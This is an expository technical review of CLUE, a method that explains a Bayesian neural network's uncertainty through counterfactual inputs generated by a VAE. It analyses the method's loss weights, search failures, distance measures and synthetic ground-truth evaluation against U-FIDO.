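A CLUE is a complete input, and the user needs to know where it differs from the original. Simply subtracting one from the other also picks up the small errors that the VAE makes whenever it reproduces an input. For images, Antorán and colleagues reduce these by squaring each pixel's difference and keeping its sign:

$$\Delta_{\text{CLUE}} = \lvert \Delta x\rvert \cdot \Delta x, \qquad \Delta x = x_{\text{CLUE}} - x_0 .$$

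A difference of 0.8 becomes 0.64 and one of 0.1 becomes 0.01, so the larger becomes 64 times the smaller instead of 8 times. Positive values mark where adding ink would make the model more certain, and negative values mark where removing ink would. Antorán Cabiscol's examples, which use the plain difference, include CLUEs that close the loops of three 9s and a 0 and erase stray vertical lines from a 7 and a 5. The method does not require the highlighted pixels to form connected regions, though Antorán and colleagues think this constraint could be useful for photographs.

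For tables, they show every change of category, but show continuous features only if they move by at least 15 percentile points within the training data. One of Antorán Cabiscol's examples uses the Boston housing data, where the model predicts house prices from 13 features of a neighbourhood. Two features move far enough to be shown. The number of pupils per teacher rises from 15.1 to 19.5, and the share of residents of low socioeconomic status falls from 34% to 16%. The aleatoric standard deviation drops from \$3,740 to \$2,290, while the predicted price rises only from \$15,050 to \$16,200. Antorán Cabiscol infers that the combination of small classes and many poorer residents made the price hard to predict, and suggests that a practitioner might add birth rates to the data.

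A second example, from the credit data, shows a weakness of the percentile rule. The CLUE shortens one of a client's payment delays from 1.00 to 0.92 months, or two to three days. The display includes this change because it counts as 26 percentile points, evidently because many clients have almost the same value. In the long tail of a feature, the rule can instead leave out large changes, since an amount at the 99th percentile can fall a great deal before it reaches the 84th. Antorán Cabiscol calls the approach "somewhat tentative" and expects a proper test of statistical significance to work better.

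The same CLUE also changes the client's gender from male to female. Antorán Cabiscol's summary of the example mentions the shorter delays and a larger payment, but not the gender. Readers need the full list of changes, because the model's uncertainty fell after all of them were made together, and the search did not test any of them alone.

### Random restarts and failed searches

The loss can have several local minima, and gradient descent finds only one at a time. The logistic model with a single feature, whose entropy peaks at $x = 0$, is an example. Suppose the decoder copies its code, so that the search moves $x$ directly, and the distance weight is 0.1. For an original input at $x = 0$, the loss is $H(x) + 0.1\lvert x\rvert$. It is 0.693 at $x = 0$, rises to 0.714 at $x = 0.4$, and falls to 0.482 at $x = 3.5$. A search that starts at 0 and only goes downhill stays there. A search from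 0.5 would reach the better solution at 3.5, and one from −0.5 would reach an equally good solution at −3.5, where the model is confident of the other class.

Antorán and colleagues therefore run the search several times, adding Gaussian noise to the starting code each time. They set the noise parameter to 0.15 as a compromise between varied results and a fast search. (Their formula uses it as a variance, which would make the standard deviation 0.39.) The searches can run together in one batch. They show five CLUEs for each of 11 ambiguous digits, and the CLUEs for a single digit often belong to different classes while still resembling the original. Comparing them could show a user which classes the model is uncertain between.

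The paper also shows four candidates for one COMPAS record. The original record describes a woman over 45 whom the model is uncertain about. Two of the seven features, days served and whether she had reoffended before, are the same in every version and do not appear in the table.

| | Original | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | over 45 | over 45 | 25–45 | 25–45 | 25–45 |
| Race | African-American | African-American | African-American | African-American | Asian |
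| Sex | female | female | male | male | female |
| Current charge | felony | misdemeanour | misdemeanour | felony | felony |
| Prior convictions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncertainty below threshold? | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

Candidate A suggests that the charge and the prior conviction contribute to the uncertainty, and C suggests that age and sex do. Neither shows whether one of its two changes alone would have been enough. D combines the same age change as C with a change of race, and it fails. These results could help a developer who wants to know which kinds of record the model handles poorly. They are not advice to the defendant, who cannot become younger or male.

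Candidate B combines the changes in A and C. Since either pair is enough, B is not the smallest change that would make the model certain. The published settings suggest a more general problem. For COMPAS, the distance weight is 2 divided by the number of input features. With seven features, each change of category adds $2 \times 2/7 = 0.57$ nats to the loss, and two changes add 1.14. The entropy of a two-class prediction can fall by at most 0.693 nats. By that arithmetic, B, C and D all have a higher loss than an exact copy of the original record, so the search had not found the minimum in any of these cases. The noise may have changed a category before the first step, and the approximate gradients may then have failed to reverse the change.

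A few of the searches on digits also failed, which Antorán and colleagues attribute to a bad starting point. They show 55 CLUEs for digits and identify two that did not lower the entropy significantly. These are illustrations and don't give a failure rate. Failures can be detected by comparing the entropy of the result with the threshold, and then discarded. Random noise gives no control over how varied the remaining candidates are, which later methods were designed to provide.

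### Networks with a single set of weights

CLUE needs a differentiable measure of uncertainty, and the entropy of an ordinary network's class probabilities can serve as one. Antorán and colleagues trained deterministic networks, which each have one fixed set of weights, on all five of their datasets. The search effectively lowered the networks' uncertainty, and it made larger changes to inputs that were initially more uncertain.

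With a single set of weights, however, all the entropy is aleatoric, so the search can lower only the network's estimate of noise in the data. A deterministic network may therefore be confident about an input far from its training data. The workflow would accept that prediction, so the user would not get a CLUE for it.

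## How the weighting parameter trades uncertainty against distance

The distance weight $\lambda_x$ sets how much uncertainty a change must remove per unit of distance before CLUE will make it. In classification, this uncertainty is measured in nats. A small weight gives confident CLUEs that may look little like the original, and a large one gives near copies that are still uncertain. As the weight varies between these extremes, the best counterfactual can jump, skipping intermediate compromises that a user might prefer.

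### The condition at an optimum

Set $\lambda_y$ to zero for now, and let $h(d)$ be the lowest entropy that the decoder can produce at distance $d$ from the original. Minimising the CLUE loss then means choosing $d$ to minimise $h(d) + \lambda_x d$. If the best distance is greater than zero, and $h$ is smooth there, the derivative must vanish:

$$h'(d) = -\lambda_x .$$

At such an optimum, moving further lowers the entropy by $\lambda_x$ per unit of distance. A higher rate would justify moving further, and a lower rate would mean the search had gone too far. This condition applies only to the next small step, so it can hold at a point that is worse than the original input.

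At the original itself the L1 distance has a corner, because moving a feature in either direction adds $\lambda_x$ per unit from the very start. The original is therefore a local optimum if

$$\left|\frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i}\right| < \lambda_x \quad \text{for every feature } i .$$

If the distance penalty outweighs the entropy reduction from any small change to a single feature, changing several features together does not help. A small combined change lowers the entropy by at most the steepest single-feature slope times the sum of the absolute changes, and the penalty on that sum is larger. The decoder only restricts which changes are possible, so if it can reproduce the original input exactly, a search of its latent space cannot improve on that input with a small change either.

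Real decoders reproduce inputs only approximately, so the search starts from a near copy of the input. Antorán and colleagues suspect that with digits the search still tends to stay near its starting point, because the encoder's code lies close to a minimum of the distance term and the entropy gradient may be too weak to pull the search away. They see this as useful, since most features stay unchanged and the search should return an input with low uncertainty as it is. It is a drawback for a very uncertain input, because the gradient is also weak near an entropy peak.

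The distance is not differentiable wherever any feature keeps its original value, and sparse explanations lie at these points. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, gives this as one reason why optimising such weighted objectives can be unstable. He avoids the problem for linear classifiers by rewriting the search as a linear programme, but this does not work for neural networks.

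### An example with one feature

Take the logistic model used earlier, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and suppose again that the decoder simply copies its code. The original is now $x = 0.5$, where the model gives the first class a probability of 62% and the entropy is 0.663 nats. The loss is

$$L(x) = H(x) + \lambda\,\lvert x - 0.5\rvert .$$

To the right of the original, the objective's slope is $\lambda - x\,p(1-p)$, where $x\,p(1-p)$ is the rate at which entropy falls as $x$ grows. This rate is 0.1175 at the original, rises to a maximum of 0.224 at $x = 1.54$, and then declines towards zero. For each of five weights, the table gives the best point and the point where plain gradient descent from the original ends.

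| $\lambda$ | Best $x$ | Entropy at the best $x$ | Descent from 0.5 ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.47 | 0.062 | 4.47 |
| 0.10 | 3.49 | 0.133 | 3.49 |
| 0.15 | 2.82 | 0.217 | 0.5 |
| 0.19 | 2.31 | 0.304 | 0.5 |
| 0.21 | 0.5 | 0.663 | 0.5 |

At a weight of 0.10, entropy falls faster than the penalty grows from the first step, so descent reaches the best point. At 0.15, the best point is still far from the original, at $x = 2.82$, where the loss is 0.56 rather than the original's 0.66. But entropy at the original falls at a rate of only 0.1175, less than the weight, so the loss rises at first and descent stays at the original. This barrier is less than 0.003 nats high and ends at about $x = 0.67$, so starting at $x = 0.7$ would avoid it.

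As the weight rises past about 0.199, the best point jumps from near $x = 2.2$, where the entropy is 0.33, to the original input. No point between the two is best at any weight.

The settings that Antorán and colleagues published would do worse than plain descent here. Even at a weight of 0.10, Adam's first three steps take $x$ only to about 0.8, and each lowers the loss by less than 1% of its starting value. The stopping rule would then end the search with the entropy still above 0.6.

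### Compromises that no weight selects

The gap comes from the shape of the trade-off curve, which plots the lowest attainable entropy against distance. Minimising a weighted sum amounts to raising a straight line of slope $-\lambda$ from below until it touches this curve. In the example, the curve starts out nearly flat, steepens, and flattens again. The straight line from the original to $x = 2.18$ lies below the curve between those two points, so a line raised from below always touches one of them before it touches anything in between.

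*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026), a study of the design of engineering structures, gives the standard theorems on minimising a weighted sum of objectives. A solution is efficient if no other solution improves one objective without worsening another. If all the weights are positive, every minimiser of the sum is efficient. If the set of attainable outcomes, extended to include everything worse than them, is convex, then every efficient solution minimises the sum for some choice of weights. Without convexity, some efficient solutions may not minimise the sum for any choice of weights.

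Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, tested an extreme case, a curve that is concave along its whole length. For each of 99 weights from 0.01 to 0.99, the weighted sum selected one of the two endpoints.

*Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026) points out that a search for local minima can reach slightly more of the trade-off curve than a search for global minima. In the logistic example, descent from $x = 3$ with a weight of 0.21 stops at $x = 2.0$, which is not the global minimum for any weight. But no weight gives a local minimum between the original input and $x = 1.54$, because the curve is concave there.

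That stretch includes the answer a user of CLUE might well want. If the rejection threshold is 0.5 nats, the smallest change that brings the entropy down to the threshold moves $x$ from 0.5 to 1.39, a distance of 0.89. If we instead lower the weight gradually, descent first leaves the original when the weight is just below 0.1175. It then continues to $x = 3.24$, where the entropy is 0.16, so the change is three times as large as necessary.

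Other objectives do reach the smaller change:

- **A hard limit.** We can minimise the distance subject to $H \le 0.5$. De Weer and colleagues' theorems guarantee that a limit of this kind can reach every efficient solution, though the problem has no answer if the limit is too strict. Later versions of CLUE put a hard limit on the distance in latent space instead.
- **A target.** With a target entropy of 0.5 nats, the formula of Wachter and colleagues, which puts a rising weight on the squared gap to the target, would bring $x$ steadily closer to 1.39.
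- **The larger of two terms.** Minimising $\max(H,\ 0.56\,\lvert x - 0.5\rvert)$ gives $x = 1.39$ directly. Frommann tested a close relative of this formula and found that it could select points in the interior of the concave curve.

The problem is probably common among the inputs that CLUE has to explain. In logistic regression with any number of continuous features, the trade-off curve starts concave for every input whose entropy is above about 0.47 nats. Antorán and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5 for credit data, so if their BNN behaved like logistic regression, every rejected client would be affected. A BNN's entropy is more irregular, but it must also flatten near its peaks.

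### Setting the weight in practice

Antorán and colleagues chose $\lambda_x$ for each dataset by cross-validation, so that the uncertainty and the distance penalty came out at a similar size. They report the weight multiplied by the number of input features $n$. The multiplication turns the sum of changes into an average,

$$\lambda_x \sum_i \lvert\Delta x_i\rvert = (\lambda_x n)\cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lvert\Delta x_i\rvert ,$$

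which makes the strength of the penalty easier to compare between datasets of different sizes. The table adds the weight on a single feature, and the rejection threshold for each dataset. LSAT here is a set of law students' grades, and Wine contains quality scores for red wines.

| Dataset | Uncertainty measure | Features | $\lambda_x \times$ features | $\lambda_x$ | Rejection threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
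| LSAT | standard deviation | 4 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 1 |
| COMPAS | entropy | 7 | 2 | 0.286 | 0.2 |
| Wine | standard deviation | 11 | 2.5 | 0.227 | 2 |
| Credit | entropy | 24 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| MNIST | entropy | 784 | 25 | 0.032 | 0.5 |

Antorán and colleagues explain that MNIST has a larger weight, 25, because many pixels are black in every image. These pixels hardly ever change but still count towards the average change, so they lower it, and the larger weight compensates. Even so, the weight per pixel is the smallest in the table. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white adds 0.032 nats to the loss. The largest possible fall in entropy, 2.303 nats for ten classes, can offset about 72 such changes.

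For tabular data, the weights are high enough to rule out many explanations. In the COMPAS data, where most features are categorical, changing one category adds 0.57 nats to the loss. For any rejected defendant with an entropy below that, the true minimum of the loss leaves every category unchanged. In the credit data, changing a category adds 0.25 nats, so a client whose entropy is just above the threshold of 0.5 can have at most one changed category at the minimum.

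Choosing the weight that makes the two terms similar in size is only a rule of thumb, because the optimum depends on how fast entropy falls with distance, and the sizes of the terms do not measure that rate. In the logistic example, the two terms at the best point are closest to equal just before the jump, where the entropy is 0.329 and the penalty is 0.334. The rule would therefore give almost exactly the weight at which the answer is least stable. This is partly an accident of the example, but the rule does not prevent it.

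A weight also does not carry over from one model to another. If we double the coefficient in the logistic model, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-2x})$, entropy falls up to twice as fast and a weight of 0.21 no longer keeps the input where it is. More generally, Frommann writes that the effect of a weight depends on how the criteria are scaled and on the shape of the trade-off curve. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) rejects weighted sums because the weights are usually arbitrary and each run considers only one trade-off.

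One remedy is to try many weights and look at the whole range of results. Antorán and colleagues did this with a logarithmic grid of weights when they compared CLUE with other methods. They found that once the weight is large or small enough, pushing it further in the same direction hardly changes the distance or the uncertainty removed.

With a very large weight, the search returns the closest copy of the original that it can find, though the distance never reaches zero because the decoder is imperfect. Lowering the weight makes entropy matter more, but entropy cannot fall below zero, so further cuts eventually add distance for little reduction in entropy. In the logistic example, cutting the weight from 0.01 to 0.001 moves the best point from 6.5 to 9.1 but lowers entropy by only another 0.01 nats. CLUE's limit on the number of steps would end the search before it reached either point.

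Saturation also makes it harder to compare methods. On MNIST, CLUE removed more uncertainty than U-FIDO, which masks and refills pixels, but U-FIDO always made smaller changes. No pair of settings gave the same distance for both, so Antorán and colleagues compared them using a single score, taken from the best compromise between uncertainty and distance on each curve.

The useful range for digits seems to include the published value. Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *δ-CLUE*, tried weights of 0 and about 0.03 on the eight most uncertain MNIST test digits, while also limiting how far the search could move in latent space. The penalty greatly reduced the distances and raised uncertainty by an amount they considered acceptable. Eight digits are too few to settle on a value, but the results suggest that a search without a penalty makes many changes that do little to reduce uncertainty.

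### Keeping the prediction the same

The prediction weight $\lambda_y$ controls a separate trade-off, between lowering the entropy and keeping the original prediction. Without it, the search may lower the entropy by moving to another class. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021) applied CLUE to uncertain 4s from MNIST, and the classifier labelled 87% of the results as 4 and the rest as other digits. A CLUE that changes the class doesn't help a user who wants to know what would have made the model sure of its original answer.

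Antorán and colleagues varied $\lambda_y$ on all five datasets, using the test points above the rejection threshold. As $\lambda_y$ rose, the predicted class changed less often. Strong penalties generally removed less uncertainty, which is to be expected, since they rule out some of the ways to reduce it. On LSAT, Wine and COMPAS, however, a small penalty removed more uncertainty than no penalty.

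They do not explain that result. For COMPAS, it may be because the penalty helps the search leave its starting point. Suppose the cross-entropy compares the new probabilities with the class the model originally predicted. In the logistic example, the penalty is then $-\lambda_y \ln p$. Its slope at the original input is $-0.378\,\lambda_y$, so it favours greater confidence in the first class from the first step. With $\lambda_x = 0.15$, descent stays at $x = 0.5$ if $\lambda_y = 0$, but if $\lambda_y = 0.1$ it reaches $x = 2.88$ and the entropy falls from 0.663 to 0.208. This cannot explain the result for LSAT and Wine, which are regression problems, because their penalty is a squared error, which has zero slope where the prediction is unchanged.

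On COMPAS, the predicted class never changed, whatever the value of $\lambda_y$. Antorán and colleagues explain this by citing earlier work which found that two features, age and previous convictions, are enough to predict the outcome. They argue that the other features affect only the model's confidence, and that CLUEs change only those other features. But all four of their COMPAS candidates in the previous section's table change the age, the number of prior convictions or both, which contradicts the second claim.

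On MNIST, with $\lambda_y$ at around 0.7, the classifier's predictions for the CLUEs were closer to the true labels than its predictions for the original digits. A very strong penalty would preserve the original mistakes along with the correct answers, but a moderate one allows the class to change only when the model's first answer was slightly more probable than another. Redrawing an odd digit in a more typical form may then favour the right class. Antorán and colleagues did not see this improvement on any other dataset. They also found this value of $\lambda_y$ using the same test digits on which they report the improvement, so it would need checking on new digits before anyone used CLUE to correct predictions.

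### Which distance to use

Changing the weight $\lambda_x$ multiplies every distance by the same factor, so it does not change which of two altered inputs is closer to the original under the L1 distance. Tuning the weight therefore cannot correct an unsuitable distance measure.

L1 distance can be a poor measure of how similar two images look. For example, if a white vertical stroke 2 pixels wide and 20 tall moves 2 pixels to the right on a black background, 40 pixels turn black and another 40 turn white, for an L1 distance of 80. Erasing the stroke changes only 40 pixels, so the blank image is closer to the original by this measure, even though the shifted stroke looks almost the same to a person and the blank image does not. At the published MNIST weight, the shift would add about 2.6 nats to the loss, which is more than the largest possible entropy for ten classes. CLUE's loss would therefore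 always be lower with the stroke left where it was than with it moved, even if its being 2 pixels out of place were the only reason the model was uncertain.

Ley and colleagues measured the effect on a real digit. They shifted it horizontally, vertically and diagonally, and divided each distance from the original by the distance between the original and an empty image. They did this with L1 and Euclidean distances, in pixel space and in latent space, and concluded that none of these measures is robust to shifts of even 5 pixels. Measuring distance between latent codes therefore does not avoid the problem. The test used a single digit, but the arithmetic for the stroke applies to any thin line.

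Other possible distance measures include some that ignore shifts, as well as the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how features vary together. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of one and their correlation is 0.9. Raising both by one unit gives an L1 distance of 2, and so does raising one by a unit while lowering the other by a unit. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 1.05 for the first change but 20 for the second, because the two features usually rise and fall together.

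Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, give a more basic reason to use the data in this way. They show that, for linear regression, penalising squared distance is equivalent to assuming that counterfactuals come from a Gaussian centred on the original. That assumption does not involve the distribution of real inputs at all. They propose instead to treat the original and the counterfactual as two correlated draws from the data. In the Gaussian case, if the data have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and $\alpha$ is the correlation between the draws, the counterfactual $x'$ follows

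$$x' \mid x \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\big(\mu + \alpha(x - \mu),\ (1-\alpha^2)\,\Sigma\big).$$

As the correlation $\alpha$ approaches 1, the counterfactual becomes a copy of the original, and when $\alpha$ is 0, it is another draw from the data. The correlation therefore acts as a distance weight, but even its weakest setting gives realistic inputs. CLUE's decoder also helps keep counterfactuals realistic, but its distance term assigns the same distance to a change that follows the usual pattern in the data and one that breaks it.

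It may be possible to rely less on distance. In *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025) list the dependence on distance between features among the open problems of counterfactual explanation. They built one method that uses only uncertainty estimates and another that also uses distance, and found both highly competitive with existing methods. However, they aimed to change a model's prediction, and they tested only tabular data, so their results don't cover shifted images.

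Antorán and colleagues say that the best distance depends on the task, and Wachter and colleagues describe their own choice as a starting point to be refined for each subject. For a handwritten digit, a small shift should add almost nothing to the distance. In a medical scan, the position of a shadow may be what the doctor needs to check, and if the distance ignored shifts, the search could move the shadow without penalty.

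## Tests against a synthetic ground truth, and the dependence on the generative model

CLUE searches for inputs with low predictive entropy, so low entropy in its results shows only that the search worked. The noisy digits from a single gradient step also had low entropy but explained nothing. A user needs to know whether the change removed something that made the input hard to classify, such as a gap in a stroke, or merely exploited a quirk of the BNN. Real data can't be used to check this, because a real image comes with one label and no record of how probable the other labels were. Antorán and colleagues therefore tested CLUE on artificial data, for which they could compute those probabilities.

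### A data source with known uncertainty

The artificial data come from a variational autoencoder with arbitrary conditioning (VAEAC). This is a generative model of inputs and labels together, and it can predict any of these variables from the rest. In particular, it gives a probability for every possible label of an input. The test has four steps:

1. Train the VAEAC on a real dataset, and from then on treat it as the true source of the data.
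2. Sample artificial inputs and labels from it, and use them to train the BNN and CLUE's own VAE.
3. Sample more artificial inputs, and generate counterfactuals for those with high BNN uncertainty.
4. Use the VAEAC to compute the true label probabilities of each counterfactual, and how likely such an input is to occur.

Suppose the VAEAC gives an artificial digit equal chances of being a 4 or a 9, so its true entropy is 0.69 nats. One counterfactual changes scattered pixels, and the BNN now predicts a 9 with high confidence. If the VAEAC still gives 50–50, the true entropy has not fallen and the counterfactual scores zero. Another counterfactual closes the gap at the top of the digit, and the VAEAC now gives 95–5. This lowers the true entropy to 0.20 nats, so the counterfactual scores 0.49.

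The artificial data must include odd and ambiguous inputs, or there would be no uncertainty to explain. VAEs tend to smooth away the details that make inputs odd or ambiguous, though a large latent space helps prevent this. But many codes drawn at random from a large space fall in the gaps between clusters that Antorán Cabiscol had mapped, and decode to malformed digits. Antorán and colleagues therefore trained a second VAE on the codes of the first, as Dai and Wipf proposed in 2019. The second VAE learns which codes correspond to real inputs, and the digits sampled through it look clean.

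### Informativeness, relevance and the knee-point distance

Informativeness is the amount of uncertainty that a counterfactual removes. For aleatoric uncertainty, it is the average fall in true entropy, or in true variance for regression:

$$\Delta H_{\text{gt}} = \mathbb{E}\big[H_{\text{gt}}(y \mid x_0) - H_{\text{gt}}(y \mid x_c)\big].$$

Here $x_0$ is the original, $x_c$ is the counterfactual, and "gt" (ground truth) marks quantities computed with the VAEAC.

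Epistemic uncertainty is a property of the BNN, so the VAEAC can't provide a true value for it. Antorán and colleagues instead use the average fall in the BNN's error, $\Delta err_{\text{gt}}$, where the error is the distance between the BNN's prediction and the VAEAC's most probable label. A BNN should make larger errors where it has seen little data, so moving an input to a region where it has seen more should reduce them.

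The error is an imperfect substitute for epistemic uncertainty because it also depends on aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose the true probabilities are 55–45 and every set of weights in the BNN predicts exactly that. The BNN's epistemic uncertainty is zero, but its cross-entropy error is $-\ln 0.55 = 0.60$ nats. Moving the input to where the true and predicted probabilities are both 95–5 cuts the error to 0.05 nats. Judged by error, the counterfactual appears to reduce epistemic uncertainty, even though that uncertainty was already zero.

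Relevance is measured by the L1 distance between the counterfactual and the original, and by the counterfactual's likelihood under the VAEAC, which indicates whether it lies near the data manifold.

Each method has a setting that trades informativeness against relevance, such as CLUE's distance weight. To compare whole trade-off curves, Antorán and colleagues reduce each to a knee-point distance. Let $u$ be the uncertainty removed at a given setting, as a fraction of the most that CLUE or its rival U-FIDO removes at any setting. Let $d$ be the L1 distance, as a fraction of the largest that either method reaches. The knee-point distance is then

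$$K = \min_{\text{settings}} \sqrt{\frac{(1-u)^2 + d^2}{2}} .$$

A method that removes 80% of the maximum uncertainty at 40% of the maximum distance scores 0.32. Zero is perfect, and the nominal worst score is 1. A more useful reference point than 1 is 0.707, the score for returning the original input unchanged ($u$ and $d$ both zero), so a method that scores about 0.7 has achieved almost nothing.

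$K$ also depends on how extreme the tested settings are, because they determine the maximum distance. Suppose method A removes 80% of the uncertainty at a distance of 20, and method B removes 50% at a distance of 5. If the largest distance in the experiment is 50, A scores 0.32 and B scores 0.36, so A is better (lower is better). If the largest distance is 25, A scores 0.58 and B scores 0.38, so B is better. Small differences in $K$ therefore should not carry much weight.

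### U-FIDO

Besides the one-step gradient method, Antorán and colleagues adapted FIDO, which Chang and colleagues had designed to explain classifications. The adapted version, U-FIDO, looks for features to hide and refill. Each feature $i$ has a mask value $b_i$, which is 1 if the feature keeps its original value and 0 if a new value replaces it. The new values are the averages that a generative model, again a VAEAC, predicts from the features that remain:

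$$x_c(b) = b \odot x_0 + (1-b)\odot \mathbb{E}\big[x_{\text{hidden}} \mid x_{\text{kept}}\big],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. U-FIDO does not search over masks directly. It learns a probability $\rho_i$ of keeping each feature, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\rho) = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \rho}\Big[H\big(x_c(b)\big) + \lambda_b \sum_i (1-b_i)\Big].$$

The second term penalises each replaced feature. (The paper writes this penalty as the sum of the $b_i$, which would penalise features for staying the same, so its mask is probably reversed in one of the two formulas.)

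U-FIDO can leave a feature unchanged, whereas CLUE passes every feature through its decoder. But U-FIDO can only fill a hidden feature with an average. If half of the plausible completions of a digit have ink at some pixel and half do not, the average is grey, and the digit may remain ambiguous. U-FIDO also has to learn 784 probabilities for an image, while CLUE adjusts 20 numbers.

### Results on five datasets

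These are the knee-point distances when L1 distance measures relevance. Lower is better, and each figure comes from three runs.

| Dataset (features) | Uncertainty | One gradient step | CLUE | U-FIDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT (4) | epistemic | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| | aleatoric | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| COMPAS (7) | epistemic | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| | aleatoric | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Wine (11) | epistemic | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
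| | aleatoric | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Credit (24) | epistemic | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| | aleatoric | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| MNIST (784) | epistemic | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| | aleatoric | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

CLUE and U-FIDO win four comparisons each. CLUE is clearly better on MNIST, and U-FIDO is better on LSAT, where CLUE's aleatoric score of 0.64 is fairly close to that of an unchanged input. One likely reason is that the VAE for LSAT has four latent dimensions for four features, so it compresses nothing and offers little protection to offset its reconstruction errors.

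Antorán and colleagues conclude that CLUE performs best on the higher-dimensional datasets. The MNIST results support this, but the Credit results are split, and MNIST is the only image dataset of the five. They also write that the gradient method does poorly on every dataset except COMPAS, where they think it benefits because two features are enough to predict the outcome. But its aleatoric score on Wine is 0.03, close to the best score and well ahead of CLUE's, so a single step seems to be enough in some tabular problems.

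Adversarial changes made for one network often work on another, so the gradient method's noise on MNIST might have worked on the VAEAC as well as the BNN. If it had, the method would have scored well. Its scores of 0.66 and 0.68 are close to the 0.707 for making no change, so the test did detect the adversarial noise.

The COMPAS results are less encouraging. All three methods score 0.71 for epistemic uncertainty, presumably because none reduced the BNN's error enough to beat leaving the record unchanged.

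Replacing L1 distance with likelihood under the VAEAC makes CLUE look better:

| Dataset | Uncertainty | One gradient step | CLUE | U-FIDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | epistemic | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0 |
| | aleatoric | 0.672 | 0.070 | 0 |
| COMPAS | epistemic | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| | aleatoric | 0.122 | 0.044 | 0.303 |
| Wine | epistemic | 0.691 | 0 | 0.224 |
| | aleatoric | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0 |
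| Credit | epistemic | 0.623 | 0 | 0.233 |
| | aleatoric | 0.454 | 0.009 | 0.628 |
| MNIST | epistemic | 0.682 | 0.273 | 0.450 |
| | aleatoric | 0.698 | 0.146 | 0.516 |

According to the paper's text, CLUE does best in 8 of these 10 tasks, but in the paper's table it is best outright in six and ties on COMPAS. U-FIDO is best in the other three.

This comparison penalizes a counterfactual by the amount of likelihood it loses relative to the original, with no penalty if it is more likely. (The paper prints the subtraction in the opposite order, probably by mistake, since that would penalize counterfactuals more likely than the original.) A method could therefore score well by replacing every ambiguous digit with the same neat 1, which would have high likelihood and low uncertainty but would not explain why the original digit was ambiguous. The likelihood scores show that CLUE's counterfactuals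 are realistic, but only the distance scores test whether they stay close to the original input, and CLUE's advantage is narrower on those.

The true probabilities are not available for real MNIST test digits, so the only measure of success is the BNN's own entropy. Antorán and colleagues ran both methods on digits above the rejection threshold. CLUE and U-FIDO often highlighted the same parts of a digit, but in almost every case CLUE lowered the entropy significantly more, while U-FIDO suggested smaller changes. This agrees with the results on the artificial MNIST data, so the pattern there is not only a product of the VAEAC. It does not show that the changes removed the true cause of the uncertainty, which the artificial data were meant to test.

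### Does a VAE ground truth favour CLUE?

Both CLUE's counterfactuals and the data in this test come from VAEs. CLUE might therefore outperform other methods because its decoder produces images similar to the VAEAC's. Antorán and colleagues reply that VAEs are flexible enough to build in few assumptions that would favor CLUE. That is hard to accept for MNIST, where the VAEAC has the same convolutional architecture as CLUE's VAE. The second VAE, which they use to sample the artificial digits, also has codes of only 8 numbers, compared with 20 for CLUE's VAE, so the artificial digits may vary less than real ones and be easier for CLUE to reproduce.

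Informativeness depends only on the probability of a label given an input. CLUE's VAE is trained on inputs without labels, so it cannot have learned the label probabilities used in the test. Still, the VAEAC's label probabilities are most trustworthy for inputs like those it generates, and a decoder trained on such inputs will tend to produce similar ones.

They also argue that U-FIDO has a generative model and so would gain as much as CLUE. This is at least partly right, since U-FIDO's model is even the same type as the ground truth. But U-FIDO keeps many of the original input values in its counterfactuals, while CLUE's decoder generates every value. The argument does not apply to the comparison with the gradient method, which has no generative model.

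Finally, they argue that the gap between CLUE and U-FIDO is widest for the likelihood measure, which depends most on the VAEAC. They offer this in CLUE's defence, but it is what one would expect if the VAEAC did favour CLUE. The natural way to settle this would be to repeat the test with a different kind of ground truth, such as a diffusion model or a simulator with known label probabilities.

### When the autoencoder removes the uncertainty

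The search starts from the VAE's reconstruction of the input, so a weak VAE can spoil the explanation before the search begins. Antorán and colleagues passed uncertain MNIST digits through VAEs of different capacities, without any search. With low-capacity VAEs, reconstruction alone greatly reduced the BNN's entropy. Such a VAE replaces an unusual stroke with a more typical one, and the difference image then shows the VAE's reconstruction error.

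The total fall in entropy has two parts. If $\hat x_0$ is the reconstruction,

$$H(x_0) - H(x_{\text{CLUE}}) = \underbrace{H(x_0) - H(\hat x_0)}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{H(\hat x_0) - H(x_{\text{CLUE}})}_{\text{search}} .$$

Suppose a digit has an entropy of 1.2 nats, its reconstruction 0.4 and its CLUE 0.1. The search accounts for only 0.3 of the 1.1 nat reduction. The other 0.8 comes from reconstruction, which doesn't use the BNN and would produce the same image for any classifier. CLUE's display squares the pixel differences, which hides small reconstruction errors but not large ones such as a missing stroke. Showing the reconstruction and its entropy next to the CLUE would take little extra work and let the user see how much of the reduction came from reconstruction.

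As the generative model's capacity grew, its reconstructions kept more of the original uncertainty, and the CLUEs reached about the same entropy with smaller changes to the input. Datasets with more features needed larger latent spaces, and the published settings range from 4 dimensions for LSAT and COMPAS to 20 for MNIST.

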